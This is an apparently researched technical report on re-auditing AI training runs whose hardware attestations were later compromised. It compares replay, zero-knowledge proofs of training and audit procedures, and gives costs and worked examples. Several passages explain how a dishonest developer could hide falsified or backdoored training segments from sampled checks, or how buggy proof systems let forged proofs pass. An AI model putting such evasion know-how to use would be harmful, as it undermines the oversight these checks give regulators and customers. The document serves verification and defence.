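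Security updates can also prevent an exact replay, which may depend on the old driver and libraries, while the auditor wants the TEE to run the latest ones. Updating the processor's firmware shouldn't change the GPU's arithmetic, but a new GPU library might choose a different routine for the same multiplication. The auditor can test for this by replaying one segment under both versions, using harmless data on a machine outside the TEE.

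### When the original hardware or software is gone

If the developer used cross-platform software such as RepOps, the loss of the original GPUs hardly matters. OPEN-1B's replay program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. Someone still has to preserve that program and keep it working.

For most runs, the auditor needs the same type of GPU, the same compiled software and the same division of work. A version number isn't always enough to recreate the software, because some libraries time several routines when they start and keep the fastest. A saved disk image helps, but it may not record that choice.

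In principle, a newer chip could imitate the old chip's arithmetic. The auditor would need to know exactly how the old routines ordered and rounded their sums, but NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of cuDNN, its main library for neural networks. Copying the order of the sums wouldn't be enough, because chip makers also differ in how they round inside low-precision multiplications, as Rhyner and colleagues note.

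The auditor then has to go back to accepting results within a tolerance. The auditor can set it by replaying the same segment several times on the available hardware and measuring how far the results spread, as Choi and colleagues did with repeated runs. But a spread measured on new chips may understate the difference between new chips and old ones. If there is a segment that both sides accept as honest, such as one the developer originally ran under supervision, the auditor could use it to calibrate the tolerance better. A mismatch here isn't evidence of fraud until the auditor has ruled out the hardware as the cause.

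The memorization test is the most durable fallback. It looks for a statistical pattern across many documents, so small differences in arithmetic should have little effect on the result. To run it, an auditor needs the checkpoints, some of the training data, and software that can still run the model.

### What a 1% replay costs

If the 54-day run from the storage estimates used 16,000 GPUs, it took about 20.7 million GPU-hours. Hourly checkpoints would divide it into 1,296 segments. Replaying 1% of them, or 13 segments, would occupy the same cluster for 13 hours and use about 208,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the replay would cost roughly $416,000, compared with $41 million for the whole run.

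| Replay | Time on the full cluster | Cost | Chance of catching 1% false segments | Chance of catching one false segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hourly segments | 13 hours | $0.4 million | 12% | 1% |
| 300 hourly segments | 300 hours | $9.6 million | 95% or more | 23% |
| 300 ten-minute segments | 50 hours | $1.6 million | About 95% | 4% |

Replaying 1% of a run is therefore feasible, but it is a weak check. It would have a 75% chance of catching a developer who faked 10% of the segments, and it would usually miss one who faked 1%.

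Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation a replay needs for the same chance of catching widespread fraud, as the last row shows. However, it increases storage from 6.9 to 41 petabytes if the developer keeps every checkpoint in full. Shorter segments don't improve the chance of finding a single brief intrusion, which depends on the share of the whole run that the auditor replays.

These figures assume that a replay runs as fast as ordinary training. Exact methods slow down both the original run and the replay. If ordinary training costs 100 units, the published slowdowns imply:

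| Method | Original run | 1% replay | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with a tolerance | 100 | 1, plus repeats to set the tolerance | Similar hardware |
| Megatron Core's deterministic mode | 102 | 1.02 | The same hardware, software and division of work |
| CertiSum | 112–161 | 1.1–1.6 | AMD or NVIDIA chips that support its 4-bit format |
| Rounding logs | 120–140 | 1.3–1.7 | The logs |
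| OPEN-1B | 520–680 | 5.2–6.8 | A supported GPU or processor |

The teams measured these slowdowns on different models and against different baselines, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Except in the first two rows, the developer pays far more to make the run replayable than the auditor pays to replay 1% of it. A developer is very unlikely to accept a fivefold increase on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, but a 2% increase is feasible if the auditor can get the same hardware.

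The auditor may not be able to get 16,000 GPUs. If the software gives the same results however the work is divided, 1,600 GPUs could finish the 13 segments in about five and a half days. Ordinary software adds numbers in a different order on a smaller cluster, so the results may not match exactly, and the auditor would again have to decide how much difference to accept.

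## Can a cryptographic proof made afterwards replace the attestation?

A developer that kept its records can already prove a short fine-tuning run after the fact, and the proof doesn't require trusting any chip. Nobody has proved a large pre-training run this way. Most existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed, which matters a great deal for old runs.

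With a proof, unlike a replay, the auditor needs neither a cluster nor the developer's files. The developer does the extra work, and anybody can check the result, often in under a second.

### What the proof establishes

A proof of training shows that committed weights result from a stated procedure on committed data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write a training run as one repeated update, which takes the current weights, some data, a learning rate and the optimizer's state, and returns new weights. With commitments added, the full relation looks like this:

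```
public:    CD, C0, Cn       commitments to data, first and last weights
           P                architecture, settings, seed, number of steps n
private:   D, W0 ... Wn, s0 ... sn

the prover knows private values for which
    CD = Com(D),   C0 = Com(W0),   Cn = Com(Wn)
    s0 = the starting state that P prescribes
    for t = 1 ... n:
        Bt       = Batch(P, D, t)
        (Wt, st) = Step(P, W(t-1), s(t-1), Bt)
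```

*D* is the data, *Wt* the weights after step *t*, *st* the optimizer's state and *Bt* the batch of data for that step. The proof can be zero-knowledge, meaning that the auditor learns nothing about the private values except that the relation holds.

A proof of training covers the training loop itself, unlike the signature from Duddu and colleagues' training enclave. It also contains no hardware key, so extracting every key Intel has ever certified wouldn't weaken it. Even the machine that makes the proof can be faulty or hostile, because if it computes a step wrongly, it has only a negligible probability of producing a proof that passes.

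Like a replay, the proof leaves the historical claims open, such as the date of the run.

### Proving one step

*zkLoRA* (2025), by Liao, Wang and colleagues, shows how this works for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves a large model fixed and trains small matrices added to it. Later papers call the system VeriLoRA. For each step, the prover does roughly the following:

1. It converts the weights, data and intermediate results to whole numbers modulo a large prime.
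2. It commits to each array of numbers.
3. It proves the matrix products with a protocol called sumcheck.
4. It proves the other functions with lookups in public tables.
5. It opens the commitments at a few random points, so that the auditor can tie the proofs to the committed arrays.

Sumcheck lets an auditor check a huge sum without adding it up. For example, a prover might claim that the values of *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy* add up to 15 over the four inputs where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

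```
prover sends     g1(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = 5 + 5x
auditor checks   g1(0) + g1(1) = 5 + 10 = 15
auditor picks    x = 4 at random, so g1(4) = 25

prover sends     g2(y) = f(4,y) = 9 + 7y
auditor checks   g2(0) + g2(1) = 9 + 16 = 25
auditor picks    y = 10 at random, so g2(10) = 79

last check       f(4,10) = 1 + 8 + 30 + 40 = 79
```

If the prover had claimed 16 instead, it would have needed a different first line, such as 5 + 6*x*, which gives 29 at *x* = 4 instead of the true 25. It would then have had to defend 29 with another false line, and the auditor would have caught the error in the last check. Two different lines cross at most once, so the prover escapes only if the auditor picks the crossing point, which is very unlikely in real systems because they pick from an enormous range of numbers. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes about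 30 rounds.

Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and a version of the protocol checks all the entries together. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, also consists largely of matrix products. Functions such as softmax are harder to express as sums and products, so the prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table of correct pairs.

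Producing such a proof is difficult because of the volume of numbers involved. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover works through one layer at a time.

### Joining the steps

A separate proof for every step would give the auditor thousands of files to check. Recursion combines them, because checking a proof is itself a computation that another proof can cover:

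```
proof(t) shows:   (Wt, st) = Step(P, W(t-1), s(t-1), Bt)
                  and  Verify( proof(t-1) ) = accept
```

An auditor who accepts the last proof has good reason to believe that the one before it would pass too, and so on back to the starting weights.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, called Kaizen. In a test on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million parameters and 16 examples per batch, proving each training step took 22 minutes. (Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for the same system.) The final proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to check, and neither figure grows with the number of steps. Kaizen was 43 times faster than general-purpose recursion, partly because its commitments can be combined with little computation.

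One advantage of proving an old run is that different machines can prove different steps at the same time and join the proofs later, if the developer stored or can regenerate the intermediate weights. Training itself has to go in order, because each step needs the weights from the previous one.

### The best results so far

| Source | What the proof covers | Size of model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
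| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) | Full training, with recursion | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step |
| Liao and colleagues (2025) | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | LoRA training, with recursion | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |

Xia and colleagues report that proving the LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. When they ran the same software themselves on a model with 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens of input, one step took 327 seconds. Their November 2026 survey lists no system that has proved full training of a language model with billions of parameters.

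The last row comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025). It would be the strongest result in the table, since a single proof of 4 to 6 MB covers a path from public starting weights to a released model. But the 16.8 seconds is hard to interpret without the model's size, so the VeriLoRA figures are a safer basis for estimates.

Proofs of inference, where a finished model only produces an answer, have advanced faster than proofs of training. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, far less than a thousand times. But inference is only the forward part of a training step, and nobody has yet achieved this speed for the rest.

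### What the prover needs from an old run

To make the proof, a developer needs the whole training transcript, because the proof's private inputs include the data and the weights after every step. The old attestation and the final weights aren't enough. The developer usually has to replay the run to recover the weights between checkpoints.

The proof must also cover the original files. The developer probably committed to its old transcript with an ordinary hash, while proof systems use their own commitment formats. If the developer only made new commitments to the files it has today, the proof would not show that these are the files behind the old digest. The proof must also establish that they hash to that digest.

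Proving the hashes afterwards is possible but takes a lot of computation. Solberg's system can prove steps of the hash function BLAKE3, each covering up to 64 bytes, in 2.8 microseconds per step for the constraints alone. At that rate, one GPU would take about 10 hours for the 0.81 TB of weights of a 405-billion-parameter model and about 30 days for a 60 TB dataset, though many GPUs could share the work.

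Without the transcript, a developer can still prove something weaker about the finished model. With zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on it. Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. Such a proof could replace an attested accuracy figure, but despite the scheme's name, it doesn't prove training or show where the weights came from.

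Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, also avoid proving every training step. As the title indicates, they check whether the model is close to an optimum. For a large neural network, this check would probably not identify a particular training run, because many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well.

### The proof and the GPU do different arithmetic

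Even with a complete transcript, a prover may not reproduce the deployed weights, because its arithmetic may differ from the arithmetic used in training. GPUs train in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and so can represent very small numbers precisely. Most provers use fixed point, in which all numbers lie on an evenly spaced grid, because these numbers convert easily to whole numbers.

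Suppose the fixed-point values are spaced 0.000015 apart and a training step should raise a weight by 0.000005. The change rounds to zero. After a thousand such steps, the 32-bit floating-point weight has risen by 0.005, while a fixed-point weight that is rounded at every step hasn't changed. Finer spacing can reduce this effect, but it can't make the two calculations identical.

Solberg measured how the change of arithmetic affects a single pass through a trained model. The whole-number version picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Training takes thousands of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so a whole-number rerun would be very unlikely to end on the same weights as the original run.

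So a sound proof of an old run, if it uses fixed-point arithmetic, may commit to weights that nobody has ever used. The developer could release that new model instead. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, proof-friendly arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3%, which some developers might accept. But customers who used the original model in 2026 would learn nothing about that model from the proof.

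Alternatively, the developer could prove each training step separately, starting from the stored weights, and show that the fixed-point result is within some tolerance of the next stored weights. This would connect the proof to the real model, but it would also bring back the tolerance that attackers exploited in proof-of-learning.

### Proving floating-point training

The most direct remedy is to prove the GPU's own arithmetic. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to do this for BF16 and FP32, the 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point formats common in training. They argue that a fixed-point approximation is acceptable for inference but not for training, where the proof must show that the GPUs performed a particular sequence of operations.

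In this design, when the auditor picks a training step, the developer reruns it on ordinary GPUs, outside the proof, and supplies the intermediate results as private inputs. The proof shows that these results match digests from the original run. It also checks a random selection of individual operations using exact BF16 and FP32 rules, for example by recomputing one entry of a matrix product from one row and one column. This takes far less computation than repeating the training inside the proof, but it could miss a change confined to a few entries.

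The group estimates that the preparation would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable prototype would take about 36 months to build. They haven't built one yet and list thirteen open problems.

Such a proof could work for few old runs because the developer has to prepare for it during training, by fixing the order of the GPU's calculations and publishing digests of six arrays per layer at every step. Devices on the network also have to independently hash the traffic between machines as the run happens. A developer that can replay its run bit for bit could compute the missing digests now, but it is too late to observe the original network traffic.

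Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, take a more theoretical route. Their protocol lets both the prover and the verifier round their numbers:

```
accept  if the claimed result is within  Δ0  of the exact result
reject  (almost always) if it is more than  Δ  away         Δ0 < Δ
```

The hard part is stopping a dishonest prover from using the allowance in every round until a large error looks small. Das and colleagues prevent this by working backwards from the input to set the allowance for each check. Their result covers calculations made of additions and multiplications, and they present no training system. Their method also compares the claim with exact arithmetic, not with the GPU's rounded result. Rounding errors accumulate over a long run, so an auditor would presumably have to apply the method to short stretches.

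### What a proof would cost

Take a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps, and use the published times per step, leaving out setup and the cost of joining the proofs:

| Model | Per step | All 10,000 steps | 300 random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes | 153 days | 4.6 days |
| LoRA, 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds | 29 days | 21 hours |

The LoRA proof would take about 690 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $1,400 at $2 per GPU-hour. A hundred GPUs could finish it in about seven hours. The original run would have taken only about 40 minutes, but a company under investigation could afford the proof.

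The 54-day example pre-training run used 16,000 GPUs, cost about $41 million, and is assumed to have had a million steps. Nobody has measured the overhead of proving such a run, so the table uses three published figures for related workloads. The lowest is Solberg's for inference, the middle one is for LoRA, and the highest is an earlier estimate for training that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite and dispute.

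| Proving cost as a multiple of training | Whole run | 13 hourly segments (1%) | 300 single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.1 billion | $21 million | $0.6 million |
| 1,000 | $41 billion | $415 million | $12 million |
| 500,000 | $21 trillion | $208 billion | $6 billion |

The LoRA multiple could be too low or too high for full training. VeriLoRA commits to the fixed part of the model once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds, and then reuses that commitment. In full training all the weights change, so the prover would need new commitments after every step. But a pre-training step processes far more text than a LoRA step, which spreads the commitment time over more work.

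If proving takes 1,000 times as much computation as training, a full proof of this run would occupy the original cluster for about 148 years, which is not feasible today. Proving even a 1% sample would take ten times as much computation as the training.

The last column looks more promising, but it depends on the developer having published a digest of the weights after every step during the run, which lets the auditor pick single steps from anywhere. If the developer published only hourly digests, each segment between digests contains about 770 steps. A dishonest developer could invent the intermediate states afterwards, compute 769 of the steps correctly and hide the whole discrepancy in the remaining one. To rule that out, the auditor has to ask for a proof of every step in a chosen segment, at the prices in the middle column.

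Replaying 1% of the same run costs about $0.4 million. Proofs therefore make most sense where a replay is impossible, for instance because the law forbids the developer from showing anyone the data and the two sides can't agree on a machine they both trust.

### Proving that the old quote was valid

There is a much cheaper proof that a developer might offer. Instead of proving the training, it could prove that the old quote passed verification:

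```
the prover knows a quote q for which
    VerifyQuote( q, Intel's root certificate ) = accept
    the report-data field of q = h(d)
```

Here *d* is the list of digests for the run. Checking a quote takes a few signature checks and comparisons, so this proof would take almost no computation compared with proving a run. It would also be small, easy to verify and mathematically sound.

A cryptographic proof that a quote passed verification doesn't help after a compromise. Someone who has stolen the signing key can write a false quote that passes, then make a valid proof that it passed, even if the training run never happened. Imamura describes attestation as a kind of zero-knowledge proof backed by hardware, whose guarantee holds only while nobody has broken the hardware's root of trust. A cryptographic proof based on such an attestation depends on the same condition.

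A proof that hides the quote can even make an audit harder, because the auditor can't see which chip signed the quote or check that chip's certificate against a revocation list published later. An auditor offered such a proof should also ask for the original quote. A dated proof would show that the quote existed by that date, but an ordinary timestamp does this more simply.

### What the proof itself rests on

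Proofs of training replace trust in a chip with trust in mathematics and software, and both can fail.

The commitments have to be binding, meaning that the prover can't open one commitment to two different sets of data. VeriLoRA's commitments use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Commitments built from hash functions would probably remain binding. Some schemes, including KZG, also need public parameters generated from a secret number that must then be destroyed. Anyone who kept the number could forge proofs, much as someone with a leaked signing key could forge attestations.

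A stored proof also needs a substitute for the auditor's random choices, since a reader in 2030 wasn't there to make them. Most systems derive these choices by hashing the prover's earlier messages, and their security analysis assumes the hash function's outputs are truly random. Under that assumption, Solberg puts the error of Sable's proofs at about one in 2^103.

Software bugs are the more likely problem. Sable calculates modulo a prime *p* of about 2.1 billion, so 1 and *p* + 1 are equal in its arithmetic. If the programmer forgets to limit the size of a sum, a prover can swap one number for the other and the proof will still pass.

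Lookups have a subtler version of this fault. The prover shows that two long sums of fractions are equal, one computed from the values it used and the other from the public table. A false value adds the same fraction to the first sum each time it appears, so if it appears exactly *p* times, those fractions add up to zero modulo *p* and the check misses it. Proving one sequence of 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, enough for this to happen. Sable prevents it by splitting the lookups into batches smaller than *p*.

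Researchers can rule out some of these errors with computer-checked mathematics. According to Solberg, Anthropic has done this for the protocol of FlashProve, its system for proving inference, but has only tested the C++ and CUDA code that implements the protocol.

The auditor also has to confirm that the software encodes the right training procedure. A proof covers only the steps written into the software, so it will pass even if the programmers left out a data filter that the developer claims to have used.

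A serious bug in the verifier would cast doubt on every proof it had accepted, much as a processor flaw casts doubt on attestations. But a developer that still has the transcript can prove the same run again with corrected software, whereas a chip can't attest to a run that is already over.

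## What should an auditor do with each affected run?

An auditor can keep a training attestation if the only problem is a key that leaked after an independent party had timestamped the signature. If the flaw could have altered the run, the auditor has to repeat the training. If the developer didn't keep enough to repeat it, the auditor should usually withdraw the attestation. These are recommendations, because no law, standard or published proposal appears to have a rule for training attestations whose hardware later turned out to be compromised.

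### The nearest existing rules

Laws on AI training don't depend on attestation yet. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. A US order required developers to report large runs until the government revoked it in January 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that all three approaches rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

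Proposals for international agreements include such checks, but they mostly concern future training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing, which would protect only future runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that developers share workload logs with auditors, who would check them by hand. Those logs could also help auditors recheck an old run, if somebody kept them.

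The closest formal rule concerns login devices. A security key attests to its make and model when a user registers it with a website. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard for such logins, covers the case where an attacker compromises the authority that certifies these attestations. It recommends that a website with a strict policy remove any device registered under that authority after the date of the compromise, or trust it only as much as a device that certifies its own attestation. The next sentence of the standard refers to the date of revocation instead, so it is not entirely clear which date counts.

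When a device key leaks, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2025) asks the manufacturer for the date of the compromise and provides a status report that can identify the affected batch. If the report doesn't identify a batch, websites should reject all new registrations of that model. This instruction doesn't cover registrations they have already accepted.

Financial auditing has a fuller procedure in *AS 2905*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors. It applies when an auditor learns of facts that may already have existed on the date of a report. The auditor checks that the information is reliable, then considers whether it would have changed the report and whether anyone still relying on the report would care. If so, the client should publish a correction. If the investigation will take a long time, the client should tell known users not to rely on the report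 in the meantime.

For training runs, this test separates broken isolation from later key theft. An isolation flaw was already in the machine when it signed the attestation, even if nobody knew. A key theft a year later didn't affect the run, so it matters only if the auditor can't show that the signature was made before the theft.

PCAOB's *AS 2901* covers audits in which the auditor left out a necessary procedure but nothing suggests that the accounts are wrong. A flawed processor with no sign of tampering is a similar case, because the auditor relied on a protection that was incomplete. The version scheduled for 15 December 2026 doesn't apply if people have probably stopped relying on the report. The same test is useful for old models, since there is little point in rechecking the run behind a model that nobody uses.

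### A procedure for each run

1. Search the stored attestations for the chips, certificates and version numbers that the manufacturer has named. A run is affected if any one of its servers was.
2. Work out whether the flaw could have altered the run, produced a false record later, or both.
3. Fix the doubtful period. For a leaked key, it starts when somebody with a reason to cheat could first have extracted the key. For broken isolation, it covers all the time the machine ran a flawed version.
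4. Warn relying parties if the remaining checks will take more than a few days.
5. Check the timestamps, and find out how much of the training transcript survives.
6. Decide separately for each claim that somebody relies on:

```
if the flaw could neither alter the run nor produce a false record:
    keep

else if only a key leaked, and an independent timestamp on the
        signature is older than the doubtful period:
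    keep

else if the claim is computational and the transcript is complete:
    recheck
        match:     reissue
        mismatch:  withdraw, unless different hardware explains it

else if a neutral party controlled the machine during the run,
        and the signature provably dates from then:
    downgrade

else:
    withdraw
```

The first step works only if the auditor can search the archive by certificate and chip. For the same reason, W3C recommends that websites store the intermediate certificates they receive at registration.

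To reissue an attestation, the auditor signs a new statement about the repeated training, with the new date. To downgrade one, the auditor leaves it on file with a note explaining the doubt, and each relying party decides whether the remaining evidence is enough. If the auditor withdraws it, relying parties have only the developer's own claims about the run.

If a developer refuses to hand over its records, the PCAOB has the auditor warn the client's board first, then tell regulators and known users to stop relying on the report. The auditor can simply state in the notice that the client hasn't cooperated, and should not comment on anyone's motives. Baker and colleagues point out that an international agreement could go further and presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as nuclear inspectors do. That presumption would be unfair to a developer that was legally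 required to delete data, so a contract or regulation should make an exception.

### Three runs at one developer

Consider an invented developer with three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar.

The developer trained Alder in April 2025 on servers at an independent hosting company. The servers had no known isolation flaw, and a timestamp authority stamped the attestation on the day the run ended. In 2026 the hosting company sold the servers, a buyer extracted a signing key, and the manufacturer revoked the key.

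The developer trained Birch and Cedar in November 2025 on its own Intel servers. The servers ran TDX module 1.5.16, which contains the race condition that Intel disclosed the following February. Each run used 1,000 GPUs for ten days, or 240,000 GPU-hours, and cost about $480,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. For Birch, the developer used deterministic software, kept the full transcript and published its digest in a public log. For Cedar, it kept only the quote.

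| Model | Outcome | Cost | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Keep | Perhaps two days of an auditor's time | The whole attestation |
| Birch | Recheck, then reissue | About $480,000 | The weights follow from the stated data, code and settings |
| Cedar | Withdraw | Little directly, but about $480,000 to train a replacement | The developer's own account |

For Alder, the auditor confirms that the timestamp covers the hardware's signature and asks the hosting company who had access to the servers before the sale. The buyer couldn't have forged a report that already existed in 2025.

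Birch needs more work because its attestation could be false even though the signature is genuine. Replaying 24 of its 240 hourly segments would cost $48,000 but have only a 10% chance of finding a single false segment. Since an intruder could have planted a backdoor in one segment, the auditor repeats the whole run from the recorded seed. The digest of the final weights matches, so the auditor can issue a new statement.

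This doesn't restore everything that Birch's old attestation supported. The log entry still shows that the transcript digest existed in November 2025, but nothing shows that the training data stayed secret. If it included patient records, the developer should treat them as possibly exposed to whoever controlled the host software.

For Cedar, the auditor can't replay the run because the records are missing, and a cryptographic proof would need the same records. A timestamp wouldn't help either, because the server had the flaw during the run. The auditor can still test how the finished model behaves, but can't verify where it came from. If a neutral company had run the servers, the auditor could have downgraded the attestation instead of withdrawing it.

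Cedar's missing records would have taken little storage. A full replay doesn't need intermediate checkpoints, so the training data would take up most of the space. One trillion tokens would need about 4 TB, which fits on a single hard drive.

### Models and certificates that depend on an affected run

Suppose a law firm fine-tuned Birch to review contracts, and a testing laboratory certified Birch's score on a benchmark. Both worked on sound hardware. In this sketch, *D* is Birch's training data, *W* its weights, *D2* the law firm's data and *W2* the fine-tuned weights:

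```
training:      D      ->  W        in doubt
fine-tuning:   W, D2  ->  W2       sound
evaluation:    W      ->  score    sound
```

The fine-tuning attestation still shows how the law firm got from *W* to *W2*. But if the firm promised its clients that no pirated books went into the model, that promise also depends on the first line, so it remains in doubt until somebody rechecks Birch's training.

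A less obvious weakness of the evaluation certificate is that its value as evidence of ability depends on the training data. Imamura describes an attested audit that ties benchmark scores to the digest of a weight file, and such a certificate is true however the weights were produced. But if somebody secretly trained Birch on the benchmark's questions, its genuine score no longer shows that it can solve new problems.

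A replay of Birch that ends with the same digest repairs the first line and leaves the others unchanged. The law firm doesn't have to fine-tune again, and the laboratory doesn't have to repeat its test, because their certificates refer to a weight file that hasn't changed. The same holds in Imamura's scheme when a rebuild produces an identical program. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses weight digests in this way to link training, evaluation and deployment.

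If a replay produces weights that are close to the originals but not identical, the auditor may accept the difference as hardware noise. Customers can then keep using the original weights, and the later certificates still match that file, but the looser the auditor's tolerance, the weaker the evidence that the recorded training produced those weights. If the developer releases the retrained weights instead, they have a new digest, and everyone downstream has to fine-tune and test again. Cedar's customers would have to do this if the developer trained a replacement.

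An auditor can easily recheck some steps by repeating them and comparing digests. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) recommends splitting the process into parts, because data preparation and quantization (storing weights with fewer digits) can give identical output each time. Only the training steps then need harder methods.

Fine-tuning that ran on a flawed machine needs its own recheck. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system in which a client repeats recorded blocks of fine-tuning inside a TEE and allows for small floating-point differences. Checking a block requires only its starting and ending states, so several machines can check different blocks at once. The recheck is possible only if the fine-tuning provider recorded those states during the original run.

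The auditor also has to find the dependent models. In a record system such as Atlas, from Spoczynski and colleagues, an auditor can search for every later record that refers to Birch. No such list of dependents exists for a model that anyone can download, but the auditor can publish the affected digest so that people who built on the model can look it up.

Doubt can also spread through a shared signing key. The prototype platform in *AIBoMGen* (2026) signs all its training records with one key pair, so a single leak would cast doubt on every customer's records. The paper suggests that a production system use separate keys for each customer or project, which would limit the damage.

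### Preparing for the next flaw

Developers can take several measures before a run starts. Here is roughly what each would have cost for Cedar and how it would have changed the outcome:

| Measure | Extra cost | Effect on Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral host | The host's profit margin | Downgrade instead of withdrawal |
| Second run on another vendor's processors | About $480,000 | Matching weights would have confirmed the result |
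| Sampled replay during training | Up to about $91,000 | Probable detection of widespread tampering |
| Contract on rechecks | Legal fees and a cash reserve | The developer would have had to keep the transcript |

A developer that uses a neutral host still has to prove where the run took place. Besides the endorsement in Microsoft's attestations, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes two other options. Google signs a statement for a service that runs customers' software in containers, and a project called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm who controls a machine. The essay argues that using witnesses can't scale because somebody has to verify every processor, but it might be feasible for the roughly 125 servers behind a run like Cedar. The remaining risk is that the host colludes with the developer or obeys a secret government order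 to hand over data.

Attestations from two vendors are less independent than they look if they come from the same server, as TEE.fail showed for Intel and NVIDIA. A stronger arrangement is to train twice, once on Intel servers and once on AMD servers that a different company operates, and compare the weights. An exact match is more likely if both runs use the same type of GPU. The same essay notes that extra operators make the result more trustworthy, since one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy, but weaken secrecy, since each one holds the data. If the developer owns both sets of servers, it can attack both.

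Some independent evidence comes from outside the main chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network and captures the traffic for later checks. The design is still schematic, so its cost is unknown. Baker and colleagues expect chip-based and external monitoring to remain open to circumvention until research advances, whereas whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology. They do need at least one insider who is willing to talk.

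Routine replay during training is more developed. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that records a fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data at every step, and repeats randomly chosen steps. To save time, it fingerprints a compressed version of the weights. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that doesn't show up in the compressed version must alter many weights, so a cheat can't hide by editing just a few.

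On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. At 19%, a developer who uses it on every run saves time over doing full replays later only if more than about one run in five would need a replay. Its sampled checks are also weaker than a full replay.

The main weakness of Liu and Sharma's fast version is that the checking program runs on the trainer's machine. The program is deliberately hard to read, and they assume the trainer can't reverse-engineer or imitate it. A cryptographic proof could replace that assumption, but it would be slower. Ge and colleagues use a TEE as the checker instead, which brings back the risk of a hardware flaw. An auditor who repeats the sampled steps on its own machines avoids both problems but needs access to the data and weights.

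A contract can settle who pays for a recheck before a dispute arises, though it can't make an attestation more reliable. The developer could reasonably pay if it owned the affected hardware, and a customer could reasonably pay for any checks beyond an agreed sample. The contract should also state how long the developer must keep the transcript and how long the auditor must follow security advisories. Under *AS 2905*, a financial auditor has no duty to keep looking for problems after the report date. That would be a poor default for hardware whose manufacturer publishes new flaws several times a year.

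The clause that triggers a recheck should cover vendor advisories, key revocations and published attacks as well as flaws with a CVE number, because WireTap and Battering RAM don't have one. Even a well-written clause won't help much if the developer has gone bankrupt by the time somebody finds the flaw, so a cautious customer would ask for the money for a recheck and a copy of the transcript to be in escrow from the start.
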